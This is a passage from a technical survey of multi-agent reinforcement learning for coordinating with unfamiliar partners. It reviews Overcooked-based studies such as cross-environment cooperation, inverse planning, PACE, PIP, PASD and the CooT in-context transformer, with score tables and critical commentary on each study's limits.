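|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

With varied starts, the gap in Forced Coordination almost disappeared. It fell less in Coordination Ring, from 118 points to 71, partly because the agents also became better with their own copies. Their score with unfamiliar partners was close to the score of ordinary agents with their own copies. Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor coverage of states causes most of the failures, and that the original game is therefore unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination.

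That conclusion seems slightly too strong. The saved states came from games between the same agents that later took the test, so they probably included traffic jams caused by clashing conventions. An agent that starts a practice game face to face with its copy in a narrow corridor has to learn a way past. This would help it with a partner who walks the other way, whether we call the original problem a clash of conventions or an unfamiliar situation. The experiment also used only programs trained with one algorithm. Gessler and colleagues accept that the old kitchens are a harder test when partners vary more in skill and strategy, as people do.

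### Kitchens with hidden recipes

In the original game, both cooks see everything, so each can work out a good joint plan from the current state. They fail only if their plans clash immediately. Gessler and colleagues built a new version, also called OvercookedV2, in which training on more situations is not enough.

In their tests, each cook sees only two cells in every direction. There are two possible recipes, and a sign displays the current one, but only one cook can get close enough to read it. The game draws a new recipe at random after each correct delivery, and a wrong soup loses 20 points. The random draws keep two agents from memorizing a sequence of moves and ignoring what they see, as they could in a game that always unfolded the same way. Because of the penalty, a cook who ignores the partner and alternates between the two recipes earns zero on average.

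The three types of kitchen differ in how the second cook can find out the recipe. The table gives average scores for the simpler kitchen of each type. The last four columns are scores with strangers trained by the same method.

| Kitchen | How the second cook can find out | Self-play with own copy | Self-play | Varied starts | Other-play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination | The first cook can pay to press a button that reveals the recipe | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
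| Test-Time Protocol Formation | The game signals when a delivery was correct | 145 | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Demo Cook | The first cook can put the right ingredient in the pot | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |

The self-play agents invented codes, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter to signal the recipe. This also let them avoid the penalty for using the button. Strangers did not know the codes, and many pairs stalled or kept delivering the wrong soup. Varied starts helped little in the first two kitchens. In Demo Cook they recovered more than half of the lost points, so unfamiliar situations explain part of the failure there. In the larger Demo Cook kitchen, agents trained with varied starts scored 192 with their own copies and 60 with strangers.

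Fictitious Co-Play's low scores are partly due to weak training. Its population came from only eight self-play agents, and in Demo Cook it scored just 22 when paired with a copy of itself. But better training with any fixed code would not solve the second kitchen, where the two cooks have to agree on a code while they play. None of the four methods taught agents to do this. Gessler and colleagues did not test the new kitchens with people.

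### Self-play in many kitchens

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, asked whether varying the environment could replace varying the partner. Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), is ordinary self-play except that a program generates a new kitchen for every game. The agent maximizes

E[ S(π, π; m) ], averaged over kitchens m,

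where S(π, π; m) is the score that the agent and its copy earn in kitchen m. The rules of cooking stay the same in every kitchen, and only the starting state changes: where the walls, objects and cooks are. The method is therefore closely related to the varied starts of Gessler and colleagues, but it doesn't need games between separately trained agents.

An agent trained in a single ring-shaped kitchen can get a perfect score by always walking clockwise. A memorized route is useless when the pots and onions move every game, so training favours rules about objects, such as taking an onion to whichever pot still needs one. Separately trained agents are more likely to agree on such rules because the objects' positions often make one division of the work clearly better. When no division is clearly better, self-play can still settle on an arbitrary convention.

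Jha and colleagues first tried the idea in a small game. Two agents start on opposite sides of an empty grid. They earn 3 points for each timestep they stand on different goal squares and lose 1 point every timestep. In the fixed version, both goals are equally far from both agents, so self-play pairs adopt conventions such as "red goes up, blue goes down". Fictitious Co-Play agents learned to respond to their partner, but failed when the goals moved. The CEC agents trained with random positions and never saw the fixed version. When they played it with strangers, they scored 0.931 of the maximum, compared with 0.955 for a perfect partner. The difference equals a delay of one or two timesteps in a game of 100.

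Without their recurrent memory, the agents could not earn a positive score in this game even after 300 million timesteps of training.

In Overcooked, the agents trained for 3 billion timesteps, which takes about five hours on one graphics processor at the speed Jha and colleagues report. In the five standard kitchens, CEC averaged 131 points with strangers and beat self-play, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T, although those agents had trained in these kitchens. In 100 newly generated kitchens, the Fictitious Co-Play and E3T agents scored zero. Training CEC for another 100 million timesteps in a single standard kitchen raised its score with strangers there but lowered it in the 100 new kitchens.

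Eighty people then played 200-timestep games with each type of agent, half of them in Counter Circuit and half in Coordination Ring. CEC scored significantly higher than Fictitious Co-Play (p < 0.001) but lower than E3T. Even so, participants rated CEC the most adaptive, the most enjoyable and the least frustrating agent, and it collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC gives way to people even when their plans are poor, which makes it pleasant to work with but lowers the score.

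### How new the kitchens are

The kitchen generator starts with the walls of one of the five standard layouts. It removes everything else and places a pot, an onion dispenser, a plate dispenser and a serving counter where a cook can reach them. Then it adds a second set of objects, picks starting positions for the cooks and sometimes rotates the kitchen. It rejects a kitchen only if every object is in the same place as in a test kitchen. An agent tested in Counter Circuit has therefore trained in kitchens with the same walls but a different arrangement of objects.

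In *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) object that this gives the agent too much information about the test. Their benchmark generates training kitchens without using the test layouts and adds 32 test kitchens, made by mirroring, rotating and squeezing simple ones. When they retrained CEC agents and tested them in these kitchens, the agents averaged 0.46 points, or about one soup in every 43 games.

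No other method did well either. Agents trained in random kitchens averaged 13 points in the 32 test kitchens and 4 in the five standard ones. The best method was a version of PAIRED, in which a second network learns to design kitchens that some agents can solve and others cannot. It averaged 20 points in the test kitchens and 13 in the standard ones. An agent trained in the five standard kitchens averaged 217 there, which shows that the network could learn them. With unfamiliar partners, the PAIRED agent was often only slightly better than one acting at random.

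Some of these failures come from the training kitchens. About a quarter of the random ones were impossible to solve, and the agents practised for about 400 million timesteps instead of 3 billion. Jha and colleagues guarantee that every kitchen is solvable, but they do so by reusing five sets of walls. The CEC test in the 32 kitchens was only a preliminary analysis, but the low score suggests that CEC agents learn to handle rearranged versions of familiar kitchens rather than kitchens in general.

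### Varying kitchens and partners together

Training across varied environments does not remove every convention, as a simple foraging game shows. Two agents on a grid with two goals earn points only when both reach the same goal and stay there. Zhang and colleagues tested agents with familiar and new partners, and with familiar and new goal locations. All the methods did well when the partners and goal locations were both familiar. Self-play and Fictitious Co-Play failed when the goal locations were new. CEC handled new goal locations but did worse with new partners. When both were new, CEC scored about half as much as Zhang and colleagues' own method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP).

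The game may be harder for CEC than the earlier one because the agents have to choose the same goal. If each is closer to a different goal, one of them must go to the farther one, and it is not always obvious from the grid which agent should. Separately trained agents can resolve this in different ways.

CECP follows the two-stage recipe of the population methods, but varies the kitchen in both stages. Six partners learn separately by self-play across the full range of generated kitchens. As in Fictitious Co-Play, the researchers add earlier versions of each partner, which gives a population of 18. The ego agent then trains with these partners in varied kitchens, maximizing

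J(π) = E[ S(π, π_p; m) ], averaged over kitchens m and partners π_p.

An earlier attempt to combine the two kinds of variety had failed. When Jha and colleagues trained CEC agents with E3T's partly random partners, the average score with strangers in the standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28. This may be only weak evidence against combining them, because E3T is hard to set up well. *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* (2025) points out that its level of randomness needs careful tuning for each task. But Jha and colleagues suspected that so much variation would also require larger networks and longer training.

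Zhang and colleagues addressed this by giving the agent a second task: predicting what the kitchen will look like at the next timestep. A recurrent network compresses everything the agent has seen so far into a vector zₜ. One part of the network uses zₜ to choose the agent's action aₜ, and another uses zₜ and aₜ to predict the next state sₜ₊₁. The prediction loss is

L = −log p(sₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ),

which is small when the network gave a high probability to what actually happened. Training maximizes J − λL, where λ sets the weight of the prediction task.

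This encourages the memory to store information about the partner because, in Overcooked, the current state and the two cooks' actions determine the next state. The network already has its own action, so the main thing left to predict is what the partner will do. Suppose the partner is at a point in the ring where half the population goes left and half goes right. A network that remembers nothing about this partner can only give each direction a probability of ½, for a loss of log 2, or 0.69. If the partner's earlier moves show that it will go left with probability 0.9, the average loss falls to about 0.33. The network may still not learn about individual partners, though, since it can also improve its predictions by learning what cooks usually do.

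When paired with other programs, CECP scored significantly higher than the earlier methods across the five standard kitchens. It also beat CEC in 100 new kitchens, where methods trained in one kitchen failed. CECP scored highest with human proxies as well. Without the prediction loss, its score with unfamiliar partners was clearly lower throughout training.

A simple classifier could tell from the agent's memory, zₜ, whether a partner was an early, middle or late version, and it became more accurate as the game went on. It could not do this with CEC's memory. The agent also used this information. In one Coordination Ring situation, the upper pot needed one more onion and the nearer pot needed two. With a skilled partner, the agent tended to put its onion in the nearer pot, apparently expecting the partner to add the last one. With a weak partner, it tended to complete the upper pot itself.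 Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this shows the memory tracks general skill, but not that it captures what a particular partner intends to do.

It is less clear that the partners' variety explains the improvement. The researchers measured how differently the members of each population behaved in the same situations, with zero meaning identical behavior. CECP's partners averaged 0.30 over the five kitchens, almost the same as Fictitious Co-Play's 0.31 and well below CoMeDi's 0.43. CECP's partners were more alike than Fictitious Co-Play's in Coordination Ring (0.25 against 0.38), as we would expect if varied kitchens discourage conventions, but less alike in Asymmetric Advantages (0.39 against 0.24).

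### The test with 73 people

Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned 73 participants to Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. After a tutorial, participants played six 200-timestep games in random order, one with each type of agent: CECP, CEC, Fictitious Co-Play, Maximum Entropy, CoMeDi and PACE, which rewards an agent for identifying its partner. After each game, they rated the agent from 1 to 5 on seven questions.

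CECP had a significantly higher average score than every other agent. The paper shows the scores and ratings in charts without listing exact values. Participants rated CECP the most adaptive agent, and said it was less frustrating and got in their way less than the others. Its predictions of people's movements were better than chance, and more accurate in games with higher scores. The skill level that the classifier read from CECP's memory loosely matched people's self-reported experience with Overcooked.

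Zhang and colleagues left out some strong competitors, including E3T, which had scored higher than CEC with people in the same two kitchens, as well as GAMMA, GOAT and State-Blocked Coordination. They paired the version of their agent without the prediction loss only with other programs, so it is unclear how much of the agent's advantage with people comes from prediction.

CECP also needs a lot of training. The six partners and the ego agent each need 3 billion timesteps, 21 billion in total. State-Blocked Coordination used 30 million timesteps in the experiments of Kang and colleagues, but it has to train again for each kitchen. By this rough count, CECP needs less training only if the agent has to work in more than about 700 kitchens.

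An agent that can work in 700 kitchens may still be unable to do a different job, because all the kitchens in these experiments have the same actions, recipe and reward, and both cooks can see everything. Zhang and colleagues leave tests in OvercookedV2, which has hidden recipes, for future work. The games with people lasted only 200 timesteps, enough for a few soups, and each participant played with each agent once, so the scores mainly measure how well a new pair gets started. They do not show whether the agent could adapt to a partner who changed their approach after an hour.

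## Inferring a partner's intent from its actions

Agents that train with many partners or in many kitchens store what they learn about a partner in the memory of a recurrent network, where a designer cannot easily read it. An agent can also store this knowledge explicitly as a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each thing the partner might be trying to do. The agent updates these probabilities after every move.

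A planner starts from a goal and works out which moves serve it. *Inverse planning* starts from the moves and works back to the goal. For each intent on its list, the agent calculates how likely a partner with that intent would be to make the move it has just seen. It then shifts probability towards the intents that predicted the move well:

bₜ(ψ) ∝ bₜ₋₁(ψ) · P(aₜ | sₜ, ψ).

Here ψ is a possible intent, bₜ₋₁(ψ) is its probability before the move, and P(aₜ | sₜ, ψ) is the chance that a partner with that intent makes the move aₜ in state sₜ. The sign ∝ means the agent rescales the results to add up to 1. The agent applies this update, which is Bayes' rule, once per timestep.

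Suppose a soup is almost ready, and the partner might fetch a dish for it or start filling the second pot. The agent considers both equally likely. The partner then takes three steps toward the dish rack. Each step has probability 0.6 if the partner means to plate the soup and 0.2 if it means to fill the pot, so each step triples the odds in favour of plating, from 1:1 to 3:1, 9:1 and 27:1. The probability of plating rises from 0.50 to 0.75, 0.90 and 0.96. An agent that commits after one step will be wrong one time in four. Waiting for all three steps reduces that to about one time in 28 but takes two more timesteps.

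### Where the predictions come from

The updating is simple, but the agent needs a value of P(aₜ | sₜ, ψ) for every intent. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Too many cooks*, get it from a planner. Their kitchens divide each recipe into sub-tasks, such as taking lettuce to the knife or putting chopped tomato on a plate. For each sub-task, the planner estimates Q(s, a), the future reward a cook can expect after making move a in state s. The agent then assumes that

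P(a | s, ψ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a)),

where β describes how reliably the partner picks good moves. At β = 0 the partner moves at random, and at very high values it always makes the best move. In a game with six possible moves, if the best is worth 1 more than each of the others, a partner makes it with probability 0.60 at β = 2 and 0.97 at β = 5.

The agent's belief covers both cooks at once. With two sub-tasks, there are four possibilities: two ways to split them, and two in which both cooks do the same one. The agent acts on the most likely possibility. If that is a shared sub-task, it plans for both cooks and carries out its own part of the plan, which lets it pass things across a counter. Before seeing any moves, it favours the sub-tasks that take the least time.

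In nine combinations of kitchen and recipe, pairs of agents that started with sensible beliefs about their partner's intent and updated them by watching it finished in 35.3 timesteps on average. Agents with the same starting beliefs that never updated them needed 37.6, and agents that updated but started with equal probabilities needed 50.4. Sensible starting beliefs therefore saved more time than updating did. Updating helped more with three cooks (34.5 timesteps against 41.3 without it). It also helped when the cooks could assemble a salad in several orders and neither could finish it alone, because agents that did not update often got stuck, each holding something that had to be combined with what the other held. When Wang and colleagues mixed different kinds of agent, those with both sensible starting beliefs and updating averaged 48.3 timesteps, slightly fewer than the 50.0 for agents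 with fixed beliefs.

All these partners were programs. In a separate test, 45 people watched six short scenes and estimated what each cook was doing. The agent's probabilities matched their estimates better than those of four simpler models did. The agent is therefore a fair model of a human observer, but nobody compared its estimates with the intentions of people playing the game.

### Types, sub-tasks and learned codes

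Early work on ad hoc teamwork mostly inferred the partner's *type*, a complete rule for how it behaves in every situation. A type is more permanent than a sub-task, which lasts a few seconds. Designers wrote the types by hand or learned them from data. In one case that Mirsky and colleagues describe, the researchers took them from programs that many students had written for an assignment.

*Cooperating with Unknown Teammates in Complex Domains* (Barrett and Stone, 2015) applied the idea to simulated robot football. Its algorithm, PLASTIC-Policy, first plays with several known teams, learning a policy for cooperating with each one and storing examples of how that team moves. When it joins an unfamiliar team, it compares the new teammates' movements with the stored examples and follows the policy it learned for the most similar team. Other developers had created the seven teams in the experiment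 and had not designed them to play with an unfamiliar teammate.

PLASTIC-Policy multiplies each team's probability by 1 − η(1 − P), where P is the probability that the team's model assigned to the observed move and η is 0.1. One move can therefore lower a team's probability by at most 10%, even if the model gave that move zero probability. PLASTIC-Policy uses this update instead of Bayes' rule, which can let a single wrong prediction reduce the probability of a similar team to zero, after which no later evidence can raise it.

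This slows learning. In the plating example, each step would multiply the two probabilities by 0.96 and 0.92, so "plate" would reach only 0.53 after three steps and would need almost 80 steps to reach 0.96. Those 80 steps take eight seconds in the football simulator, where an attack can last 50 seconds, but a soup in Overcooked cooks in only 20 timesteps.

The method also assumes that new teammates resemble old ones. In *Making Friends on the Fly*, Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the method and a related algorithm with more than 40 unknown teams in a pursuit game and seven in football. They did nothing to make the teams similar, but the agents still found similarities they could use.

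More recent agents often replace the list of partner types with a learned code, a vector of numbers that a neural network computes from the partner's behaviour. The vector z in GAMMA is one example. A code can describe partners who fall between the known types, and nobody has to write the list. But its numbers aren't labelled, so a designer cannot tell directly from them what the agent expects the partner to do.

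Which of these is most useful depends on how far ahead the agent has to plan. Inferring the partner's type lets the agent predict what they will do with this soup and the next, but only if they resemble one of the types on the list. If the agent infers a sub-task instead, it can predict only the next few moves, but this works with almost any stranger, since most cooks fetch a dish at some point.

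### Acting to find out

When a partner's actions are uninformative or hidden from view, the agent can learn more by changing its own behaviour than by only watching. In theory, a good planner does this automatically. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) explains that a planner can work out how each of its possible actions would change its belief, and what that information would later be worth. But the computation required grows exponentially with the number of players, actions and states, so the full calculation is rarely practical.

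Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration*, train the agent to look for information instead. Their method is PACE, one of the agents in the 73-person study by Zhang and colleagues. During training, a second part of the network guesses which partner from the training pool the agent is playing with. The agent earns

r + c · p,

where r is the ordinary reward, p is the probability that the guess gives to the correct partner, and c sets the size of the bonus. With 18 training partners, p starts at about 0.06 and approaches 1 if the agent makes the partner reveal itself. The designers reduce c to zero over the course of training, so the agent finally learns to gather information only when it helps the score. With a new partner there is no bonus, because the correct answer is unknown.

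One version of Overcooked has nine recipes. The agent prepares dishes and passes them over a counter to a partner, who serves only the ones it likes and ignores the rest. A wall hides part of the kitchen, and the agent has to walk around it to see what the partner is doing there. Walking around the wall earns no immediate reward, so agents trained in the ordinary way soon learn never to do it.

Over five games with each of nine new partners, PACE succeeded 55% of the time, compared with about 10% for the other methods. Without the bonus, PACE's success rate fell to 17%, even though the network was still trained to guess the partner. Going to look about once in five games was apparently enough for the full agent.

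An agent may have to accept some losses to learn how another player behaves. In a simplified form of poker, PACE agents played more aggressively in the first ten games to see the opponent's card more often. They lost some money at first but averaged 0.047 per game over 100 games, compared with 0.027 for the next best method. In a much shorter match, later gains might not have made up for the early losses.

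All the partners were rule-based programs with fixed preferences. When Zhang and colleagues tested PACE with people, it scored lower than their own agent. The kitchens in that test had only one recipe and no walls blocking the agent's view, so PACE had less to gain from exploring. The bonus also rewards the agent for telling any two training partners apart, even if it should respond to both in the same way.

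### Partners who are out of sight

A household robot will often lose sight of the person it works with. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, study this in a burrito-making game in which each cook sees only a 7 × 7 window around itself. Their agent, PIP, uses a separate recurrent network to maintain three beliefs about the partner:

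- **Location:** which region of the map, in blocks of 2 × 2 cells, the partner is in now and will be in up to 20 timesteps later.
- **Reaction:** what the partner will do over the next nine timesteps, with the most weight on the earliest.
- **Tendency:** which actions the partner will favour from the tenth timestep to the end of the game.

The simulator supplies the correct answers during training. For location, the training target blends the partner's true position with all the places it could have reached since the agent last saw it. This discourages the network from making overly certain location estimates when the partner is out of sight. The part of the agent that chooses actions receives a summary of the beliefs and a measure of how uncertain the location estimate is.

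The location belief was more accurate than four simpler methods, including one that assumes the partner keeps walking in the same direction. Its advantage was clearest just after the partner disappeared. The reaction belief was accurate for the next few moves and then became less accurate, while the tendency belief's accuracy stayed about the same over time.

The agent also trains with better simulated partners. Yang and colleagues generate them with a GAMMA-style model, which they first train on what both cooks can see. The table compares PIP with versions of GAMMA and GOAT that the researchers retrained with the same limited view. The simulated test partners had built-in preferences, such as chopping ingredients or avoiding the washing-up.

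| Game and partners | GAMMA | GOAT | PIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burrito, Open kitchen, programs | 163.3 | 165.5 | 249.0 |
| Burrito, Hallway, programs | 57.7 | 61.5 | 78.1 |
| Burrito, Forced Coordination, programs | 19.8 | 19.0 | 25.4 |
| Burrito, Ring, programs | 48.5 | 77.3 | 125.8 |
| Overcooked, Counter Circuit, programs | 349.6 | 325.9 | 402.3 |
| Burrito, 66 people | 355.7 | 370.4 | 476.0 |

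The gain in Forced Coordination is well within the margin of error. PIP's largest percentage gain over GOAT was in the Ring kitchen, where it scored 63% higher. The central block there often hides the partner, but the partner can only move in two directions around the loop.

Each part of the method helped only a little without the other. In the Open kitchen, the better training partners alone raised GAMMA's score from 163 to 182, and the beliefs alone raised it to 183, but the two together raised it to 249. Beliefs about a partner are probably more useful when the training partners differ enough to be worth telling apart.

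How the network learns its beliefs about the partner also matters. When the researchers trained GAMMA's main network to predict the partner's position and current action, its score fell to 89. PIP keeps its beliefs in a separate network that the game's reward cannot alter. Zhang and colleagues had found that a prediction task helped an agent with a single shared memory, so separation may not always be necessary.

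In another test, the researchers cut the connection between a fully trained agent's beliefs and its choice of action. The score fell most with the partners who were hidden most often. This suggests that the agent used its beliefs when it needed them, although removing any signal that a network has learned to rely on could lower the score.

The 66 participants played one two-minute game with each agent, in random order and without knowing which was which. Forty-eight ranked PIP first. They also rated it the most predictable and the most adaptable. The study did not include a version of PIP without beliefs, so it is unknown how much of the improvement with people came from the beliefs. Training requires the partner's true position and future actions, which are easy to record in a simulator but may be hard to collect in a real home.

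### Skills without names

An agent can also learn how to respond to a partner without explicitly identifying what the partner intends. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) splits the agent into two levels. A manager chooses one of five or six numbered skills, which are not defined in advance. A controller then carries out that skill move by move until a third component triggers a new choice.

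If an agent trains its skills only for the team's score, they tend to become identical. Earlier methods prevented this by rewarding skills that lead to recognizably different situations. But an agent can earn that reward by varying its behavior in small ways that have nothing to do with the partner. DIAYN, a method of this kind, scored close to zero in three of the five standard kitchens.

The new method, PASD, compares stretches of play from games with different partners. It rewards the agent when stretches with the same skill look alike and stretches with different skills look different. This reward dominates at the start of training, and the score gradually replaces it. The aim is for each skill to become a consistent response to one kind of partner behaviour. However, the reward matches stretches by the agent's skill, regardless of whether the partners in them behaved alike, so the link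 between skills and partner behaviour has to come from the manager's choices.

The table shows scores with unfamiliar programs and with people. HiPT is an earlier two-level method.

| Layout | Programs: Fictitious Co-Play | Programs: HiPT | Programs: PASD | People: HiPT | People: PASD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 137.7 | 117.9 | 165.8 | 80.0 | 118.2 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 90.6 | 86.2 | 145.8 | 136.4 | 198.2 |
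| Coordination Ring | 83.9 | 96.0 | 101.3 | 46.0 | 60.0 |
| Counter Circuit | 51.3 | 38.1 | 57.4 | 40.0 | 62.5 |
| Forced Coordination | 36.7 | 35.6 | 46.9 | 20.0 | 35.0 |

PASD also scored highest with a human proxy in every kitchen. Ahmad and colleagues report that its advantage over HiPT with people was 22% to 47%, but the scores in their table give 30% to 75%. The largest percentage, in Forced Coordination, is less than one extra soup. Only 19 of the 25 recruits finished both sessions. Participants played only with PASD and HiPT, although Fictitious Co-Play had outscored HiPT in four of the five kitchens with programs and in all five with the proxy. The study is encouraging but doesn't show that learned skills work better with people than a good population method does.

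The researchers also played with PASD themselves in two kitchens, varying their behaviour, for instance by walking round the ring in one direction or the other. Similar human behaviour tended to trigger the same skill, and the network's internal descriptions of the skills formed separate clusters. The clusters are weak evidence, since the training reward was designed to produce them.

### Where inference fails

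Albrecht and colleagues proved that an agent using the update rule eventually makes correct predictions if its partner's type is fixed and the agent's list includes that type with a starting probability above zero. These conditions do not reliably hold with human partners. When people change their plans, the agent has to give old evidence less weight. Even a correct belief is useless if the agent does not act on it.

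The partner's true intent may be missing from the agent's list. Suppose the partner is clearing dirty counters, but the agent considers only "plate" and "fill the pot". Each of the partner's moves has probability 0.02 under "plate" and 0.01 under "fill the pot". After three moves the odds are 8:1, and the agent gives "plate" a probability of 0.89, although plating explains the moves very badly, because the rule only compares the listed intents with each other. An agent that trained with the onion-only cooks in the Distant Tomato kitchen would have the same problem with a person making tomato soup.

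One remedy is to add a "something else" intent, which gives each of the six possible moves the same probability, 1/6. Even if the agent initially gave this intent a 5% probability, that would rise to 98% after those three moves. The agent still would not know what the partner wanted, but it could fall back on cautious behaviour such as keeping out of the way. Albrecht and colleagues developed a more refined check, a statistical test that the agent runs during the interaction to measure whether a hypothesised type fits the partner's actions. They also show that an agent can sometimes complete its task even when the types on its list are wrong.

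Different intents may also produce the same moves. If the dish rack stands next to the onion dispenser, a step toward them is equally likely under both intents, and the belief stays at 0.50 however many steps the agent watches. Often the ambiguity soon disappears. In one scene from Wang and colleagues, a cook moves to put a tomato on the counter, which could mean it is about to plate the tomato or chop lettuce. A few timesteps later, plating the tomato becomes more likely.

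In other cases the uncertainty never disappears. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of a partner who cooperates for as long as the agent does. If the agent stops, a patient partner permanently stops cooperating with probability 0.1, and a touchy one with probability 0.5. The two types behave identically until the agent stops cooperating, so testing which type the partner is may end the cooperation. If the partner refuses immediately, the probability that it is touchy rises from 0.50 to 0.83 and stays there, because both types behave identically from then on.

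An agent may misread a person's mistake as a sign of intent. Suppose a person who wants to plate the soup turns toward the onions by accident. If the best move for each intent is worth 1 more than any other, that move divides the odds of "plate" by e^β, where β sets how strongly the agent expects people to choose the best move. From even odds, the probability of "plate" falls to 0.12 at β = 2 and to 0.007 at β = 5. The agent may then fetch a dish itself, so both cooks end up holding one. Lowering β reduces the effect of each mistake but slows inference. At β = 0.5, the agent needs seven consistent moves to reach odds of 27:1, compared with two at β = 2.

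No value of β accounts for mistakes that follow a pattern. A person who wrongly thinks a soup needs four onions will go back to the dispenser for extra onions every time, so the mistake looks like part of a plan.

A partner's hesitation can also mislead an agent, especially one that includes "something else" among the partner's possible goals. At β = 2, the probability of standing still is about 0.08 if the partner has a definite goal and 0.17 if it is doing "something else", so each motionless timestep roughly doubles the odds of "something else". Ten timesteps, which take less than two seconds at the speed of play in the PASD sessions, would raise its probability from 5% to about 99%, even though the person may only have stopped to think.

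## Adapting from the history of the interaction

An agent can also adapt to its partner by using a record of the games they have played together, without explicitly inferring the partner's intents, type or skills. A neural network takes this record as input whenever it chooses a move. The network's weights stay fixed, so the agent plays differently in the fifth game than in the first only because the record has changed. Researchers call this *in-context adaptation*. Language models do something similar when they learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt.

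The network is usually a transformer, as in language models. Unlike a recurrent network, it can look back at the record itself. Suppose the record contains two games in the ring corridor in which the partner always walked clockwise. If similar records were paired with clockwise moves in training, the agent will walk clockwise from the first step of the third game. An agent without a record would have to wait for its partner's first step in every game.

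### What the network learns to predict

Two of the main training methods come from research on single agents. In *Algorithm Distillation*, which Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, introduced, the designer trains ordinary reinforcement-learning agents on many tasks and saves all their games, from the first clumsy attempts to the last skilled ones. A transformer then learns to predict each action from everything that came before it, by minimizing

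L(θ) = −Σ log P_θ(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ).

Here θ is the network's weights, aₜ is the learner's action at time t, oₜ is its observation at that time, and hₜ₋₁ is its history of observations, actions and rewards up to then. Because the learner keeps improving, the network has to predict slightly better play than the history contains to predict the learner's later actions well. On a new task, the network continues its own history in the same way, so its play improves from game to game.

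The history has to be long enough to show the improvement. Laskin and colleagues found that, in small grid rooms with a hidden goal, the network needed two to four games of history to learn a near-optimal way of improving. When they trained the same network only on expert play, it failed to learn new tasks in most of their tests.

*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) trains a network, the *Decision-Pretrained Transformer* (DPT), to predict the best action directly. Given a record D from some task and a separate situation s from the same task, the network learns to predict the optimal action a* in that situation. Training minimizes −log M_θ(a* | s, D), where M_θ is the probability that the network gives to the action. The record can contain play of any quality. In one test, DPT scored 61.5 using records of random play with an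 average score of 1.1. Algorithm Distillation did worse with random records because it learns to improve on the play in the record, not to go straight to the best action.

The Coordination Transformer, or *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026), applies the second idea to partners by treating each one as a separate task. The researchers train a best-response agent for each simulated partner, record the pair's games, and teach the network to predict that agent's action in a randomly chosen situation, so the network cannot succeed by simply continuing the recorded sequence.

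| Method | Record the network reads in training | Action it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm Distillation | A learner's games in order, from clumsy to skilled | The learner's next action |
| Decision-Pretrained Transformer | Games from one task, of any quality | The optimal action in that task |
| CooT | Five games between a partner and its best responder | The best responder's action with that partner |

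Suppose a partner never picks up dishes. Algorithm Distillation would learn to predict that a beginner ignores the dishes at first and gradually starts fetching them. DPT would learn to fetch a dish even if the record shows both cooks standing beside a finished soup. CooT would also learn to fetch it, but from records in which the partner's teammate was already fetching dishes.

Lee and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, DPT is equivalent to *posterior sampling*, which means it picks a task at random, according to how probable each task is given the record, and plays optimally for that task. An uncertain agent therefore explores, although nobody trained it to. Its total shortfall from optimal play over K games grows at most in proportion to C√K, so the limit on the average shortfall per game shrinks as 1/√K. C is a bound on how much more likely any task is in the test than in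 training. If a test partner could never have appeared in training, no finite C exists and the guarantee does not hold.

Wang and colleagues cite this result to explain why CooT improves, but CooT doesn't meet the result's conditions. The proof assumes that whoever chose the moves in the training records knew only what the record had revealed so far, but CooT's best responders had already trained with their partners. The proof also assumes that the agent keeps every past game, while CooT keeps only five. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether CooT adapts.

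### CooT with simulated partners

Wang and colleagues trained CooT with 36 partners in each kitchen. Of these, 21 had private rewards, as in Hidden-Utility Self-Play, and 15 came from Maximum Entropy populations. In a test, CooT starts with an empty record and adds each 200-timestep game when it ends. During a game, it receives the current state and a few recent ones, but the record doesn't change, so most of the adaptation has to happen between games.

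CooT played 50 games in a row with each test partner. The partners were ten new programs with private rewards, or fifteen in the kitchen with several recipes. The table shows average scores per game. The imitation agent learned from the same best responders as CooT, but its only input is the current state. Bothway Coordination is a version of Forced Coordination in which both cooks can reach the onions and pots.

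| Layout | Imitation | Maximum Entropy | Hidden-Utility | PACE | CooT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 26.2 | 40.3 | 41.1 | 33.9 | 38.3 |
| Coordination Ring, several recipes | 9.0 | 16.6 | 29.4 | 4.4 | 46.0 |
| Counter Circuit | 10.8 | 1.9 | 21.4 | 2.4 | 28.3 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 108.8 | 127.4 | 134.0 | 124.1 | 129.5 |
| Bothway Coordination | 99.0 | 22.8 | 55.0 | 14.9 | 101.9 |
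| Average | 50.8 | 41.8 | 56.2 | 36.0 | 68.8 |

CooT had the highest average score, but about three quarters of its lead over the Hidden-Utility agent comes from Bothway Coordination. The imitation agent, which has no memory, did almost as well as CooT there, so most of that gain comes from copying good cooks rather than from reading the history. Counter Circuit and the kitchen with several recipes are better evidence that the history helps, because imitation did badly in both. Even so, CooT scored only 28.3 points in Counter Circuit, which is less than one and a half soups per game and 30% of what the partners' own best responders earned.

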